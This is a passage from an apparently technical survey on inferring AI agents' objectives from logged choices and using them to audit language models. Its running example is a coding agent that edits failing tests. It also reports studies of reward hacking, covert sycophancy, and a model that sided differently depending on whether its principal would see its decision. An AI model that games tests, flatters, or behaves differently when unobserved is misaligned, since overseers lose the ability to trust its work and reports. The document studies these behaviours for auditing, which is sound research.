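If the observer can tell from session numbers which sessions are incomplete, it can discard those sessions whole instead of keeping the surviving parts. Without the session that ended in a request, there are six tested sessions for every untested one. The inferred weight of testing falls to 6, which matches the inferred value of the failing test, and the false preference disappears. This works because the logit rule applies to whole trajectories when actions have deterministic outcomes and there is no discounting, and IIA lets the observer leave some trajectories out. The correction is not exact when outcomes are random.

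When the log omits a whole state, the observer can't make this calculation. Kang and colleagues try to learn rewards only in states that the agent visits, because the data contain nothing about the others. If the log omitted what followed a failing test, the observer would know that testing and its consequences were together worth log 7, but not how much each contributed.

### Confidence intervals for differences in value

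An operator may want to know how an agent's return would change if it lost permission to edit tests. According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026), estimating this change doesn't require a unique reward function. Switching between compatible rewards changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the difference between two policies stays the same. The observer can therefore use the log probabilities of the agent's choices as rewards. With the true rewards, testing and then always fixing earns 1.39, while testing and then always editing earns 0.69. With the log probabilities, they earn −0.69 and −1.39, so the difference is still 0.70. The comparison holds only if both policies face the same transition probabilities and discount factor as the observed agent.

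Without permission to edit, the coding agent would test in 5/6 of sessions and then fix the code in 4/5 of those. Its average reward would rise from about 0.87 to 0.92. Losing an option seems to help only because average reward leaves out the entropy of the agent's choices. With entropy included, the value of a session falls from log 8 to log 6, so the agent is worse off by its own standard.

In practice, the observer has to estimate the choice probabilities and the transitions, often with flexible machine-learning models whose errors carry over into the estimated return. Van der Laan and colleagues correct for this. For the return of a fixed policy π, they add the average of the following term over all logged steps:

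ρ(s) · [w · (log π̂(a | s) + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)) + w − 1].

Here π̂ is the estimated behaviour of the agent and w is π(a | s) / π̂(a | s). The factor ρ(s) measures how much more often π would visit the state than the logged agent did, and V and Q are estimated values under π. The term averages zero if all the estimates are right, and if they are slightly wrong, it cancels most of the resulting error and leaves mainly products of small errors. The researchers fit the models on some trajectories and compute the correction on others, which gives valid confidence intervals in large samples. The correction needs further terms when the policy adapts to a restricted set of actions, because the policy itself then depends on the estimates.

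In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the average error from 0.082 to 0.014 for a fixed policy and from 0.064 to 0.009 for one that adapts. The 95% intervals contained the true value in 97% of simulations for the fixed policy and 94% for the adapting policy. With 2,500 trajectories, they contained it in only 90% of simulations for the adapting policy.

Van der Laan and colleagues also reanalysed two data sets on people. One covers 731 episodes of illness among American employees, who decided each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. Ruling out doctor's visits in the first three days would reduce visits by about 0.22 per episode. The estimated return, again excluding the noise, rose by 0.38 to 0.41 depending on the discount factor. The individual rewards varied much more with the discount factor. With working and not seeing a doctor as the anchor, the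 reward for staying at home without seeing one rose from 0.18 at a discount factor of 0.90 to 0.86 at 0.99. The other covers 2,104 couples choosing contraception. Removing sterilisation as an option had almost no effect on expected births, because most of those who would have chosen it switched to temporary methods.

These intervals rest on the strong assumption that there is one known, finite set of actions and that the agent has at least some fixed minimum chance of taking each of them in every state. Under this assumption, the method can predict the effect of removing a recorded action. A coding agent breaks the assumption in sessions where it has nobody to ask, because its chance of asking is zero.

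An action missing from the log biases the estimate in a way that the observer can't detect. If the agent takes the missing action with probability p(s), the log probability of every recorded action in that state is too high by −log(1 − p(s)), which has the same effect as a bonus for visiting the state. When the log leaves out requests, testing and then always fixing appears to earn 1.54 more than submitting untested, although the true difference is 1.39. The confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, so with more sessions it narrows around 1.54.

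## Separating an AI agent's objective from its principal's

The methods so far attribute all of an agent's choices to one objective, but an AI agent usually acts for a principal, the person or organisation that gave it the task. If the coding agent edits a failing test, its principal may have wanted that, or the agent may tend to edit tests whoever it works for. An observer who fits a single set of weights to the log gets a mixture of the principal's objective and the agent's own.

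### Why delegated choices can mix two objectives

An agent's second objective may simply be how it makes choices its instructions don't cover, rather than a hidden goal. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) gives the example of a traveller asking an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may pick one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have wanted to avoid but didn't mention. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes this as a wedge between what people prefer and what an AI system chooses for them.

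An agent's choices can reflect both its principal's instructions and tendencies that those instructions tell it to avoid. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shopping site that showed eight products in two rows of four. They randomised the positions, varied prices and ratings, and fitted a logit model to the choices of three language models. GPT-4.1 gave a product in the first column about three times the weight of the same product in the fourth. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. When the instructions also told them to prioritise price, they became much more sensitive to price, but some of the position effect remained.

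### Alignment and compliance

Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, separates an AI agent's alignment from its compliance. Alignment is how similar the agent's own preferences are to its principal's, and compliance is the probability that the agent follows its principal's preferences rather than its own. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) drew a related distinction between agreement in goals and agreement in actions, and pointed out that the principal ultimately cares about the actions.

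The Luce Alignment Model combines the two properties in one formula. Let h(a) be the principal's weight for option a, g(a) the agent's own weight, and α the compliance. For a menu S (the set of options on offer), let h(S) and g(S) be the total weights of its options. The agent chooses a with probability

P(a, S) = α · h(a)/h(S) + (1 − α) · g(a)/g(S).

In each decision the agent follows one logit rule or the other, and the log doesn't show which. Several special cases are useful:

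- If α = 1, the agent is fully compliant, and its own weights have no effect.
- If α = 0, the agent ignores its principal.
- If g is proportional to h, the agent is fully aligned, and compliance has no effect.
- If g is the same for every option, the agent follows its principal in a fraction α of decisions and otherwise picks at random.

A fully compliant agent and a fully aligned one make the same choices until the principal changes. If the new principal has weights of 1, 1 and 8 for fixing, editing and asking, a fully compliant coding agent asks in 80% of sessions, while an agent with α = 0 and weights of 4, 2 and 1 still asks in 14%.

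### Odds that change when an option disappears

Suppose the principal's weights for fixing, editing and asking are 4, 2 and 1, the coding agent's own weights are 1, 4 and 8, and compliance is one half. The table shows how often the agent chooses each option, first when all three are available and then when asking is unavailable.

| Choice | Principal's rule | Agent's own rule | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
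| Fix, of three | 4/7 | 1/13 | 59/182 |
| Edit, of three | 2/7 | 4/13 | 54/182 |
| Ask, of three | 1/7 | 8/13 | 69/182 |
| Fix, of two | 2/3 | 1/5 | 13/30 |
| Edit, of two | 1/3 | 4/5 | 17/30 |

When the agent can fix, edit or ask, the odds of fixing over editing are 59 to 54. When the option to ask is removed, the odds are 13 to 17, so the agent edits more often than it fixes. If the agent followed a single logit rule, the odds would be the same in both cases, by the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

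The reversal happens because the agent mostly asks when it follows its own rule. While asking is available, 69% of its fixes and edits come from decisions in which it follows the principal. Once asking is removed, the agent must fix or edit even when it follows its own rule, and that share drops to half.

Suleymanov proves that the agent's choices satisfy IIA only if α is 0 or 1 or the two sets of weights are proportional. Even when IIA fails overall, it can hold for particular pairs. Removing a third option changes the odds between two others only if the two rules give different odds for that pair and different shares to the third option. Asking gets 14% under the principal's rule and 62% under the agent's own, so removing it greatly changes the odds between the other two. Editing gets similar shares, 29% and 31%, so removing it changes the odds of fixing over asking only from 59:69 to 41:49,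 or from 0.86 to 0.84.

An observer with a short log could miss such a small change. For an 80% chance of detecting a change at the 5% significance level, the observer needs about 650 sessions with each menu when comparing fixing with editing, but about 160,000 when comparing fixing with asking.

An agent can also have a second objective without violating IIA. The Luce Alignment Model assumes that the agent follows one objective at a time, but an agent might combine both objectives within each decision. If the coding agent averaged its own utilities with its principal's, its weights would be the square roots of 4 × 1, 2 × 4 and 1 × 8, or 2, 2.8 and 2.8. These weights form a single logit rule, so IIA holds. An observer using the Luce Alignment Model would conclude that the agent ignores its principal, although the principal's utilities count as much as the agent's own in every decision. Allouah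 and colleagues' model also combines influences within each choice, by adding the effects of position and price.

### When the observer also sees the principal's choices

In what Suleymanov calls the laboratory setting, the observer sees both the principal and the agent choose from the same menus. For the coding agent, this could mean giving a sample of failing tests to the principal. The observer then proceeds in three steps:

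1. Fit the logit rule to the principal's choices, which gives weights of 4, 2 and 1.
2. Find the compliance. Subtracting α times the principal's shares from the agent's leaves only the part due to the agent's own rule, which must satisfy IIA. With three options, the remainders for fixing and editing are 59/182 − 4α/7 and 54/182 − 2α/7. With two, they are 13/30 − 2α/3 and 17/30 − α/3. Setting the two ratios equal gives 602α = 301, so α = ½.
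3. Subtract half of the principal's shares from the agent's and double what is left. This gives 1/13, 4/13 and 8/13, which correspond to weights of 1, 4 and 8.

The terms in α² cancel in the second step because the principal's choices satisfy IIA. Suleymanov therefore gets a formula instead of a search. Write A for the agent's shares and H for the principal's, and let S and T be two menus that both contain x and y. Then α = Δ/Φ, where

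Δ = A(x, S)·A(y, T) − A(y, S)·A(x, T)

Φ = A(x, S)·H(y, T) − A(y, S)·H(x, T) + H(x, S)·A(y, T) − H(y, S)·A(x, T).

Δ is zero if the agent's odds between x and y are the same in both menus. Φ is zero if the agent's odds between x and y in one menu are the same as the principal's in the other. For fixing and editing, Δ is 43/780 and Φ is 43/390.

The model is testable because every pair of options whose odds change must imply the same compliance. When fixing is unavailable, the agent's odds of editing over asking rise from 54:69 to 1:1, which again gives α = ½. If the estimates of compliance from different pairs differed by more than chance allows, the observer would have to reject the model.

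If the agent's shares equal the principal's in every menu, the observer can't tell full compliance from full alignment. In every other case, the observer can recover α and both sets of weights, up to their scale. These are mathematical results, and Suleymanov illustrates them with invented numbers, not data from AI agents.

### When the observer sees only the agent's choices

Most logs record only the agent. Suleymanov calls this the field setting, and the method for it requires at least four options. It starts from a pair of options x and y and a guess k at the principal's ratio h(y)/h(x). For any menu S that contains both options, the observer calculates

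D(S) = k · P(x, S) − P(y, S).

If the guess is right, the principal's part cancels. What remains is proportional to 1/g(S), so 1/D(S) is proportional to the total of the agent's own weights in that menu. Such totals add up. The menus {x, y, z, t} and {x, y} contain, between them, the same options as {x, y, z} and {x, y, t}, so

1/D(x, y, z, t) + 1/D(x, y) = 1/D(x, y, z) + 1/D(x, y, t).

The agent's own ratio g(y)/g(x) satisfies this equation too, by the same argument with the roles reversed. The equation is cubic, so it can also have a third, false solution.

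In Suleymanov's example, one set of weights is 1, 2, 4 and 5, the other is 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and compliance is ¾. For the second option, the equation gives 2, 0.8 and about 1.34 as possible weights. If the true pair is 2 and 0.8, the shares imply a compliance of ¾ or ¼. If it is 2 and 1.34, they imply 0.41 or 0.59. The remaining pair would need a compliance outside 0 to 1. The same calculation gives ¾ or ¼, or else 0.06 or 0.94, for the third option, and only ¾ or ¼ for the fourth. Only ¾ or ¼ fits all three options, so the observer can identify it as the true answer and then work out which values belong together.

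The result holds generically, meaning that exceptions exist but weights and compliance drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of producing one. The matching step fails if compliance is exactly one half, as it is for the coding agent, because both ways of pairing the values then imply the same compliance. In that case, the observer has to check both pairings against the shares in other menus.

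Mathematicians had studied such mixtures before anyone applied them to AI agents. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) showed that when the mixing probability is known, the weights can be identified in all but negligibly rare cases, but it left open the case where that probability is unknown. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that menus of three are generically enough for identification if there are at least four options in total, and menus of two if there are at least five. An operator therefore doesn't have to offer every menu.

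No amount of field data is enough to tell which objective is the agent's and which is the principal's, because swapping the two sets of weights and replacing α with 1 − α leaves every choice probability unchanged. In Suleymanov's example, the same data fit an agent that follows its principal three quarters of the time and one that does so only one quarter of the time. The observer still learns how far apart the two objectives are, because swapping them doesn't change that distance.

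The two sets of weights might belong to two groups of principals rather than to a principal and an agent. If half of the coding agent's principals have weights of 4, 2 and 1 and the other half have weights of 1, 4 and 8, a fully compliant agent would produce exactly the shares in the table. Zhang and colleagues had this kind of mixture in mind, with adults and children rating the same films. An observer can check for a mixture by analysing each principal's sessions separately.

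Laboratory data can supply the missing labels if the principal's preferences are the same in both settings. Suleymanov also suggests comparing compliance between the two settings, since an agent might appear compliant when monitored and follow its own preferences otherwise. *Of Models and Tin Men* (2023) reports an early example of choices that depended on who would see them. GPT-3.5 Turbo represented a corporation while serving a customer whose interests conflicted with the corporation's. The model consistently sided with the customer when told that the corporation wouldn't see its decision. When the corporation would see its explanation, it sided with each about half the time. Pooling the two conditions would have hidden this difference.

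### False alarms from a wrong list of options

Suleymanov's method assumes the recorded menus are correct. The paper does not report what happens when they are wrong, but we can work it out by applying the model to the earlier on-call example.

Suppose the coding agent has no objective of its own and always follows its principal's weights of 4, 2 and 1. It can ask a person in only half of its sessions, but the log lists asking as an option in all of them. With three listed options, the recorded odds of fixing over asking are 8.67 to 1, as calculated earlier. If the operator makes the tests read-only, only fixing and asking remain on the list. The agent then fixes in four fifths of the sessions where it can ask and in all of the others, which is nine tenths overall, so the odds become 9 to 1. Removing the third option changed the odds between the other two, so the recorded choices violate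 IIA even though there is no second objective.

An observer who knew the principal's weights and trusted the list would calculate a compliance of one half, with the agent's own weights at 4, 2 and 0. In half its decisions, the agent would seem to follow a private rule against contacting people. In general, the calculated compliance equals the fraction of sessions in which asking was possible, so a perfectly obedient agent that could ask in a tenth of its sessions would appear to be 10% compliant. Suleymanov's model requires every weight to be above zero, but an observer with a finite log cannot distinguish a weight of zero from a very small one.

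The change in the odds from 8.67 to 9 is too small to notice in most logs. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 150,000 sessions with each menu. If both the agent and the principal gave asking a weight of 8, the odds would change from 1.67 to 2, and about 2,400 sessions with each menu would be enough. The false alarm is therefore more likely when the missing option is popular.

The pattern of violations is some evidence of whether the agent has its own objective. When only asking is sometimes unavailable, the odds of fixing over editing stay at 2 to 1 in every menu, whereas the agent with its own weights of 1, 4 and 8 reversed them. But an agent that refused to ask in half its decisions would produce the same record as one that had nobody to ask in those decisions. To distinguish them, the operator can make sure that someone is on call and that the agent knows it. The obedient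 agent will then ask in 14% of sessions with all three options, and the reluctant one in 7%.

Even with accurate menus, a test of IIA can give a false alarm. If menus depend on preferences, as in Wang's food delivery example, IIA can fail in a pooled log even when each agent follows a single logit rule. Assigning menus at random removes this selection effect, but if the agents' weights differ, the pooled log still mixes several logit rules and can violate IIA. The observer can avoid both problems by testing IIA separately for each agent, if each agent has faced several menus.

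Similar options can also make one objective look like two. The commuter in the red bus and blue bus example drives half the time whether there is one bus or two. The Luce Alignment Model can reproduce this behaviour as closely as one likes by combining an objective that almost always selects the car with another that almost always selects a bus. An observer could make the same mistake about a coding agent that can either delete a failing check or skip the test.

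### An agent that misreads its options

In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) consider an agent that has one stable preference ranking but misunderstands the menu. It might drop options or add ones that nobody offered. In their example, someone asks for the most interesting paper on political polarisation in the economics literature, and the AI system recommends one from a political science journal because it interprets "economics literature" too broadly.

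In this model, the agent reads a menu S as some other menu I(S) and picks its favourite option from I(S). The only restriction is that the reading is monotonic, meaning that if every option in S is also in T, then every option in I(S) is also in I(T). The model is deterministic, so the agent always makes the same choice from the same menu.

A coding agent might fix the code when it can fix the code, edit the test or ask, but edit the test when it can only fix or edit. An observer who assumes that the agent considers every option on the menu would see a contradiction, or perhaps a second objective. In Kops and Tsakas's model, the explanation is that the agent prefers fixing but overlooks it in the shorter menu. Since it chose editing from the shorter menu, it must also have noticed editing in the longer one, where it chose fixing. The reversal therefore reveals that the agent prefers fixing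 to editing.

Under this explanation, an agent that overlooks fixing the code in the menu of two must also overlook it when it is the only option. If the agent does fix the code when offered nothing else, it has read that menu correctly, so a stable ranking combined with monotonic misreading can't account for the reversal. Kops and Tsakas generalise this to a condition called No Shifted Cycles, which holds exactly when some ranking and some monotonic reading together explain all the choices.

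Passing the test usually leaves part of the ranking undetermined. The agent's recommendations may all match what its principal wants even though the agent's preferences differ from the principal's, as in Suleymanov's distinction between full compliance and full alignment. To identify the ranking completely, Kops and Tsakas strengthen the restriction so that I(S) lies within I(T) only if S lies within T. The agent can then misread the options only by relabelling them consistently, taking each option for exactly one option and no two for the same one. Offering the options one at a time reveals the relabelling.

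For instance, a faulty tool description might swap the names for fixing the code and editing the test. Offered only "fix", the agent edits the test, and offered only "edit", it fixes the code. Suppose the agent prefers fixing to editing and editing to asking. Given a choice between "fix" and "ask", it edits the test, which wasn't one of the options. An observer who hasn't seen what the agent does when offered a single option might conclude that it is determined to tamper with tests, even though it ranks the actions the same way its principal does.

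An agent may have misread a menu even if it always chooses an option on it. Kops and Tsakas show that, without monotonicity, any record of such choices fits any ranking, because the agent might have noticed only the option it chose. Their paper contains no experiments and leaves the case of agents that choose at random for later work.

### Evidence that separates misreading from misalignment

One-option menus are the most direct test of whether an agent reads its options correctly. Allouah and colleagues ran a similar test, giving shopping agents menus in which exactly one product met a stated requirement, such as a colour, a brand or a maximum price. The newest models they tested made almost no errors. The position effects also persisted when the agents received the products as a plain text list, so misreading the screen doesn't fully explain them.

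The tests without a stated requirement are harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the price difference was small. Errors became rarer as the difference grew, as expected if the agents had overlooked small differences. But an agent that reads every price correctly, chooses somewhat randomly and cares little about small savings would show the same pattern. The observer could ask the agent to state the lowest price before choosing. If it answers correctly and still picks a more expensive product, misreading the price is an unlikely explanation.

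In Gupta's experiment, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano always identified the user's main preference in separate requests, yet they often missed the best option. The average loss was only 0.019 for Mini and 0.057 for Nano, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models may have understood what the user wanted but made mistakes in comparing the options, which could happen without their having objectives of their own.

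Random mistakes can still violate IIA. Suppose the coding agent follows its principal's weights of 4 for fixing, 2 for editing and 1 for asking half the time, and otherwise picks at random. Its odds of fixing over editing fall from 1.46 to 1.40 when asking is no longer an option. The laboratory method would correctly give every option equal weight in the "second objective". The difference between random mistakes and a second preference matters when many copies of an agent act at once. *An Economy of AI Agents* points out that mistakes don't distort market prices if the market is large and the mistakes are independent and average zero. A preference shared by every copy would not average out.

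Changing the principal's preferences while keeping the menu fixed gives further evidence. Suppose the principal tells the coding agent never to ask, while someone remains on call. If the agent has its own weights of 1, 4 and 8 and its compliance stays at one half, it will still ask in 31% of sessions. A fully compliant agent that used to ask less often because it overlooked the messaging tool will stop asking. The operator should first check that the agent can repeat the new instruction correctly, because an agent that misread it might also keep asking.

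## Using inferred objectives to audit language models

To audit an agent by its inferred objective, the auditor estimates that objective from the agent's choices, compares it with the one the operator intended, and recommends action if they differ. Suppose the coding agent's operator wants it to ask a person at least as often as it edits a failing test. The auditor infers weights of 2 for editing and 1 for asking, so the agent fails the audit. The operator might then retrain it, rewrite its instructions or take away its write access to tests.

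Counting edited tests is simpler than inferring the agent's preferences, but the count also depends on which options the agent has. Suppose the agent has three options with weights of 4, 2 and 1, where editing the test has weight 2 and asking a person has weight 1. It edits the test in 29% of sessions when it can ask a person and in 33% when it can't. An auditor who knows the weights can tell that the agent's preferences haven't changed, and can work out what it would do under other permissions.

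### The argument and its premises

The case for acting on such an audit has five premises:

1. The agent chooses roughly as if it were pursuing a single objective.
2. The evidence determines that objective precisely enough to compare it with the intended one.
3. The operator can state the intended objective in the same terms.
4. The agent pursues the same objective in the situations that matter, including those where nobody is watching.
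5. Narrowing the difference would make the agent behave better.

Gaps in a log mainly weaken the claim that the evidence determines the objective. Suppose the operator lets the agent edit tests at most three times as often as it asks. The agent meets this limit because its true odds of editing versus asking are 2 to 1. But if nobody is on call in half of its sessions and the log doesn't show this, the auditor infers odds of 13 to 3, or about 4.3 to 1, and wrongly fails the agent.

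Stating the intended objective can also be difficult. "Edit a test only if it is wrong" is a clear instruction, but it doesn't specify a numerical weight. Because the unit of utility is arbitrary, the auditor should compare ratios of utility gaps, in which the noise level cancels, rather than single gaps. The auditor also has to decide whether a bad result reflects the agent's preferences or its principal's, which is the question the Luce Alignment Model addresses.

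### Choices between options that an experimenter sets

The simplest way to know an agent's options is to write them yourself. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and fitted a random utility model with normally distributed noise to the combined answers.

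They also used outcomes of the form "N units of X" to calculate exchange rates. For each good X, they fitted the curve

U(N) = a · log N + b,

and then found the quantities of two goods that had equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o treated about ten lives in the United States as equivalent to one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if someone asks it directly. An auditor who relied on the denial would therefore miss the pattern. To show how a developer could act on such findings, they changed a model's utilities to match those of a citizen assembly, and report that this reduced its political bias, including in new scenarios.

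The experimenters controlled both options, so they knew the choice set. However, the choices had no consequences, and deployed agents seldom choose between states of the world. Deployment logs record actions, such as sending a message or editing a file. To apply the method to these logs, an auditor would need to know what the agent expected each action to cause and which other actions it considered.

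In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave the choices consequences by requiring models to carry out the task they picked. They tested 20 models from ten providers and fitted the Bradley–Terry model (the logit rule for pairs), with an extra term for any tendency to favour the first or second position. They report the results on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1.

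In one experiment, each model chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting Roman numerals, while others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. Models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks of the same output length, and the difference was larger in more capable models.

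A second experiment used 180 real questions from Quora and 20 synthetic "leisure" questions, designed to elicit the kind of text models produce when they can write about anything. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every category of real question. In a related analysis of 514 questions, models avoided questions whose honest answer would probably be unwelcome. Such questions scored 310 points lower than otherwise similar ones, which corresponds to odds of about 6 to 1 against a model choosing them.

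A third experiment offered models tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. The models tended to prefer professional, scientific and technical tasks and to avoid real estate tasks.

The models' tendency to avoid questions that call for unwelcome honesty comes closest to an audit finding, because developers say they want assistants to be helpful and honest. Wang and colleagues call this tendency covert sycophancy. But passing over a question is different from answering it dishonestly, and a deployed assistant usually gets one question at a time. The preference for leisure questions may instead reflect how well they were written. Models preferred well-written questions in general, and a language model had helped write the leisure questions, while members of the public wrote the others.

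Here too, the experimenters set the options. Suppose an auditor applied the method to coding agents that take tasks from a shared queue. The log lists the tasks that were completed but not the others that were open at the time. An agent that starts work after others have taken the interesting tasks will complete mostly tedious ones. If the auditor assumes that the agent could have picked any task, the agent will seem to prefer tedious ones.

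### Decisions that depend on what the model believes

When outcomes are uncertain, the auditor needs to know the agent's beliefs as well as its options. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this in medical diagnosis in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*. They gave a language model facts about a patient and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. Separately, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then fitted a logit model with separate disutilities for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral.

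If p is the model's probability of illness, diagnosing illness has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the loss from a false alarm, and ruling it out has an expected loss of p times the loss from a missed case. A model that is evenly split between these two answers at p = 20% therefore acts as if a missed case were four times as bad as a false alarm. If its probability of illness were actually 50%, the same decisions would imply that it treats the two errors as equally bad.

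Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two reasoning settings of GPT-5 on cases concerning structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. They also asked each model what costs it would use, then calculated how often its decisions minimized cost under the reported costs and under the inferred ones. The last column of the table shows the result when the researchers included the model's earlier probability estimate in the prompt and inferred the costs again.

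| Model | Match with reported costs | Match with inferred costs | Match with inferred costs, probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models' reports predicted their decisions poorly. The comparison favours the inferred costs, since the researchers chose them to fit those same decisions, but three costs can't be tailored to every case. Even when the inferred costs match the decisions closely, the auditor may have learned little. In some settings the models almost always deferred. A deferral cost near zero explains this well, but the auditor learns little about how the models weigh missed cases against false alarms, because they seldom chose between them.

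Adding the probability to the prompt made the models' decisions more consistent, but it also changed the inferred costs. The models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. The objective an audit infers under one prompt may therefore not explain the model's decisions under another.

To test whether an operator could correct the costs, the researchers told the models which costs to use. The inferred cost ratios usually moved towards the target, but some stopped short and others overshot. The ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, in 25% with minimal reasoning, and most often for DeepSeek-R1.

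The audit still helped to predict where instructions would help most. The researchers calculated how much each model's losses would fall if it adopted the target costs and kept its beliefs. This prediction had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the costs each model actually adopted, which can be known only after the intervention. The effect of giving models the correct probabilities was harder to predict. The expected and actual benefits had a correlation of −0.26, because the new information also changed the costs the models appeared to use.

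Yamin and colleagues fixed the three possible answers and controlled what information the model was given. A hospital's log might not fully record either the available answers or the information. If deferring requires a specialist and none was available in some cases, an auditor who didn't know this would infer that the model weighs against deferring more heavily than it does. Missing information would distort the auditor's estimate of the model's beliefs. Suppose the model switches to diagnosing illness at a probability of 20%, but the log leaves out a symptom that it used. When the auditor gives it the logged facts and asks for a probability, its estimate is 10% in those same borderline cases. The auditor would conclude that the model treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm, when the true ratio is four.

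### Rewards inferred from a trained model's outputs

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian IRL to audit small language models, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models to avoid toxic language by rewarding outputs that a toxicity classifier scored as harmless. Because they knew this reward, they could check whether the audit recovered it.

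For each of many prompts, the auditor generated one completion with the trained model and one with the original model, called the baseline. The auditor assumed that the trained model preferred its own completion and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to these pairs. The reward was a weighted sum of features from the language model's internal representation of the text. The auditor started with a broad distribution over the weights and updated it in five rounds, each starting from the result of the last.

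The trained model never had to choose between the two completions, so these pairs are not menus. The method can still be justified. Let E(x) be the probability that the trained model produces completion x, and B(x) the probability that the baseline does. If one of the completions x and y came from each model, the odds that x came from the trained model are

E(x)·B(y) / (E(y)·B(x)) = exp(r(x) − r(y)), where r(x) = log(E(x) / B(x)).

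This is the logit rule with r as the utility. The training gave harmless outputs a reward R and penalised the model for departing from the baseline, with penalty strength β. For a given prompt, this training ideally makes E(x) proportional to B(x)·exp(R(x)/β). Then r(x) equals R(x)/β plus a constant, so comparing the two models' outputs reveals the training reward.

However, this audit reveals only what training changed. Suppose the coding agent's weights for fixing the code, editing tests and asking were 1, 2 and 1 before training and 4, 2 and 1 afterwards. Dividing the new weights by the old ones gives 4, 1 and 1, so the auditor would correctly infer that training rewarded fixing the code. But the audit can't show that the agent still edits tests twice as often as it asks, because training didn't change that ratio.

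The distribution over rewards narrowed in every round, which Bou and colleagues present as evidence that the ambiguity was shrinking. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a distribution can also narrow around a wrong answer when the model of behaviour is wrong. Dividing the data into rounds lets the auditor see how much each batch adds, but it doesn't itself remove ambiguity, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same final distribution whether the data arrive all at once or in five batches.

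The retraining check is more informative. The researchers retrained the original model with the inferred reward in place of the real one. Rewards inferred in the second round or later reduced toxicity about as much as the real reward did. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to score well without writing better text. It wandered off topic, repeated itself and stopped abruptly. A reward that fits the observed choices can therefore be a poor target for training, and retraining can reveal the problem.

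The method also worked on a measure of helpfulness, but less well, with the inferred reward identifying the trained model's completion in about 73% of pairs. A model eight times as large was hardly better. *IR³* (2026) similarly tries to reconstruct what a language model learned to pursue, to find reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward in unintended ways. It notes that researchers have seldom used IRL to audit language models after training.

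Bou and colleagues controlled both the trained model's outputs and the baseline's in every comparison. A deployment log would contain only the trained model's outputs, so an auditor would need access to the baseline and the full prompts to generate the rest. If a filter deleted toxic outputs before they reached the log, the model would appear to avoid toxic language more strongly than it does.

### Choices that no single objective fits

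A language model may not have a single objective to infer. One common test looks for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of sets of three options. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of cases in the largest models. Wang and colleagues also found fewer cycles in more capable models when the choice was between questions, with a correlation of −0.67.

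Part of this trend comes from position bias. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, so a model that always picks the first option shows no preference. Wang and colleagues' test used each choice without averaging, so the same bias creates cycles. When they excluded models with a strong position bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for questions and to −0.25 for occupational tasks, where it was no longer statistically significant.

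Researchers can also test whether a fitted utility function predicts choices they left out of the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models in four subject areas and predicted 94% of the held-out choices on average. But the held-out choices came from the same kind of question as the choices used for fitting. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, systematically varied the forced choices used in such studies and concluded that earlier work may have overstated how coherent models are. Models that could reason before answering were less incoherent.

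Ranking options consistently is also easier than valuing them consistently. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should be willing to pay $10 to swap the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested relationships like this and found that no single utility function could represent the models' answers. The models were judging what a person would pay, so the result applies to their estimates of someone else's preferences, not to the models' own preferences.

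A language model's choices can follow the logit rule even when its objective changes. The model assigns a score to each possible next token, a word or part of a word, and samples a token with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that a choice expressed as a single token therefore follows the logit rule exactly. But the scores depend on the whole prompt, including the list of options. If removing one option changes the relative scores of the others, each choice still follows a logit rule, but independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) fails. Buchanan and Foster found that models responded coherently to the economic content of their options but were also sensitive to the options' position and to the rest of the menu. To test their method, they trained a model to have two particular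 levels of risk aversion, and the method recovered both accurately.

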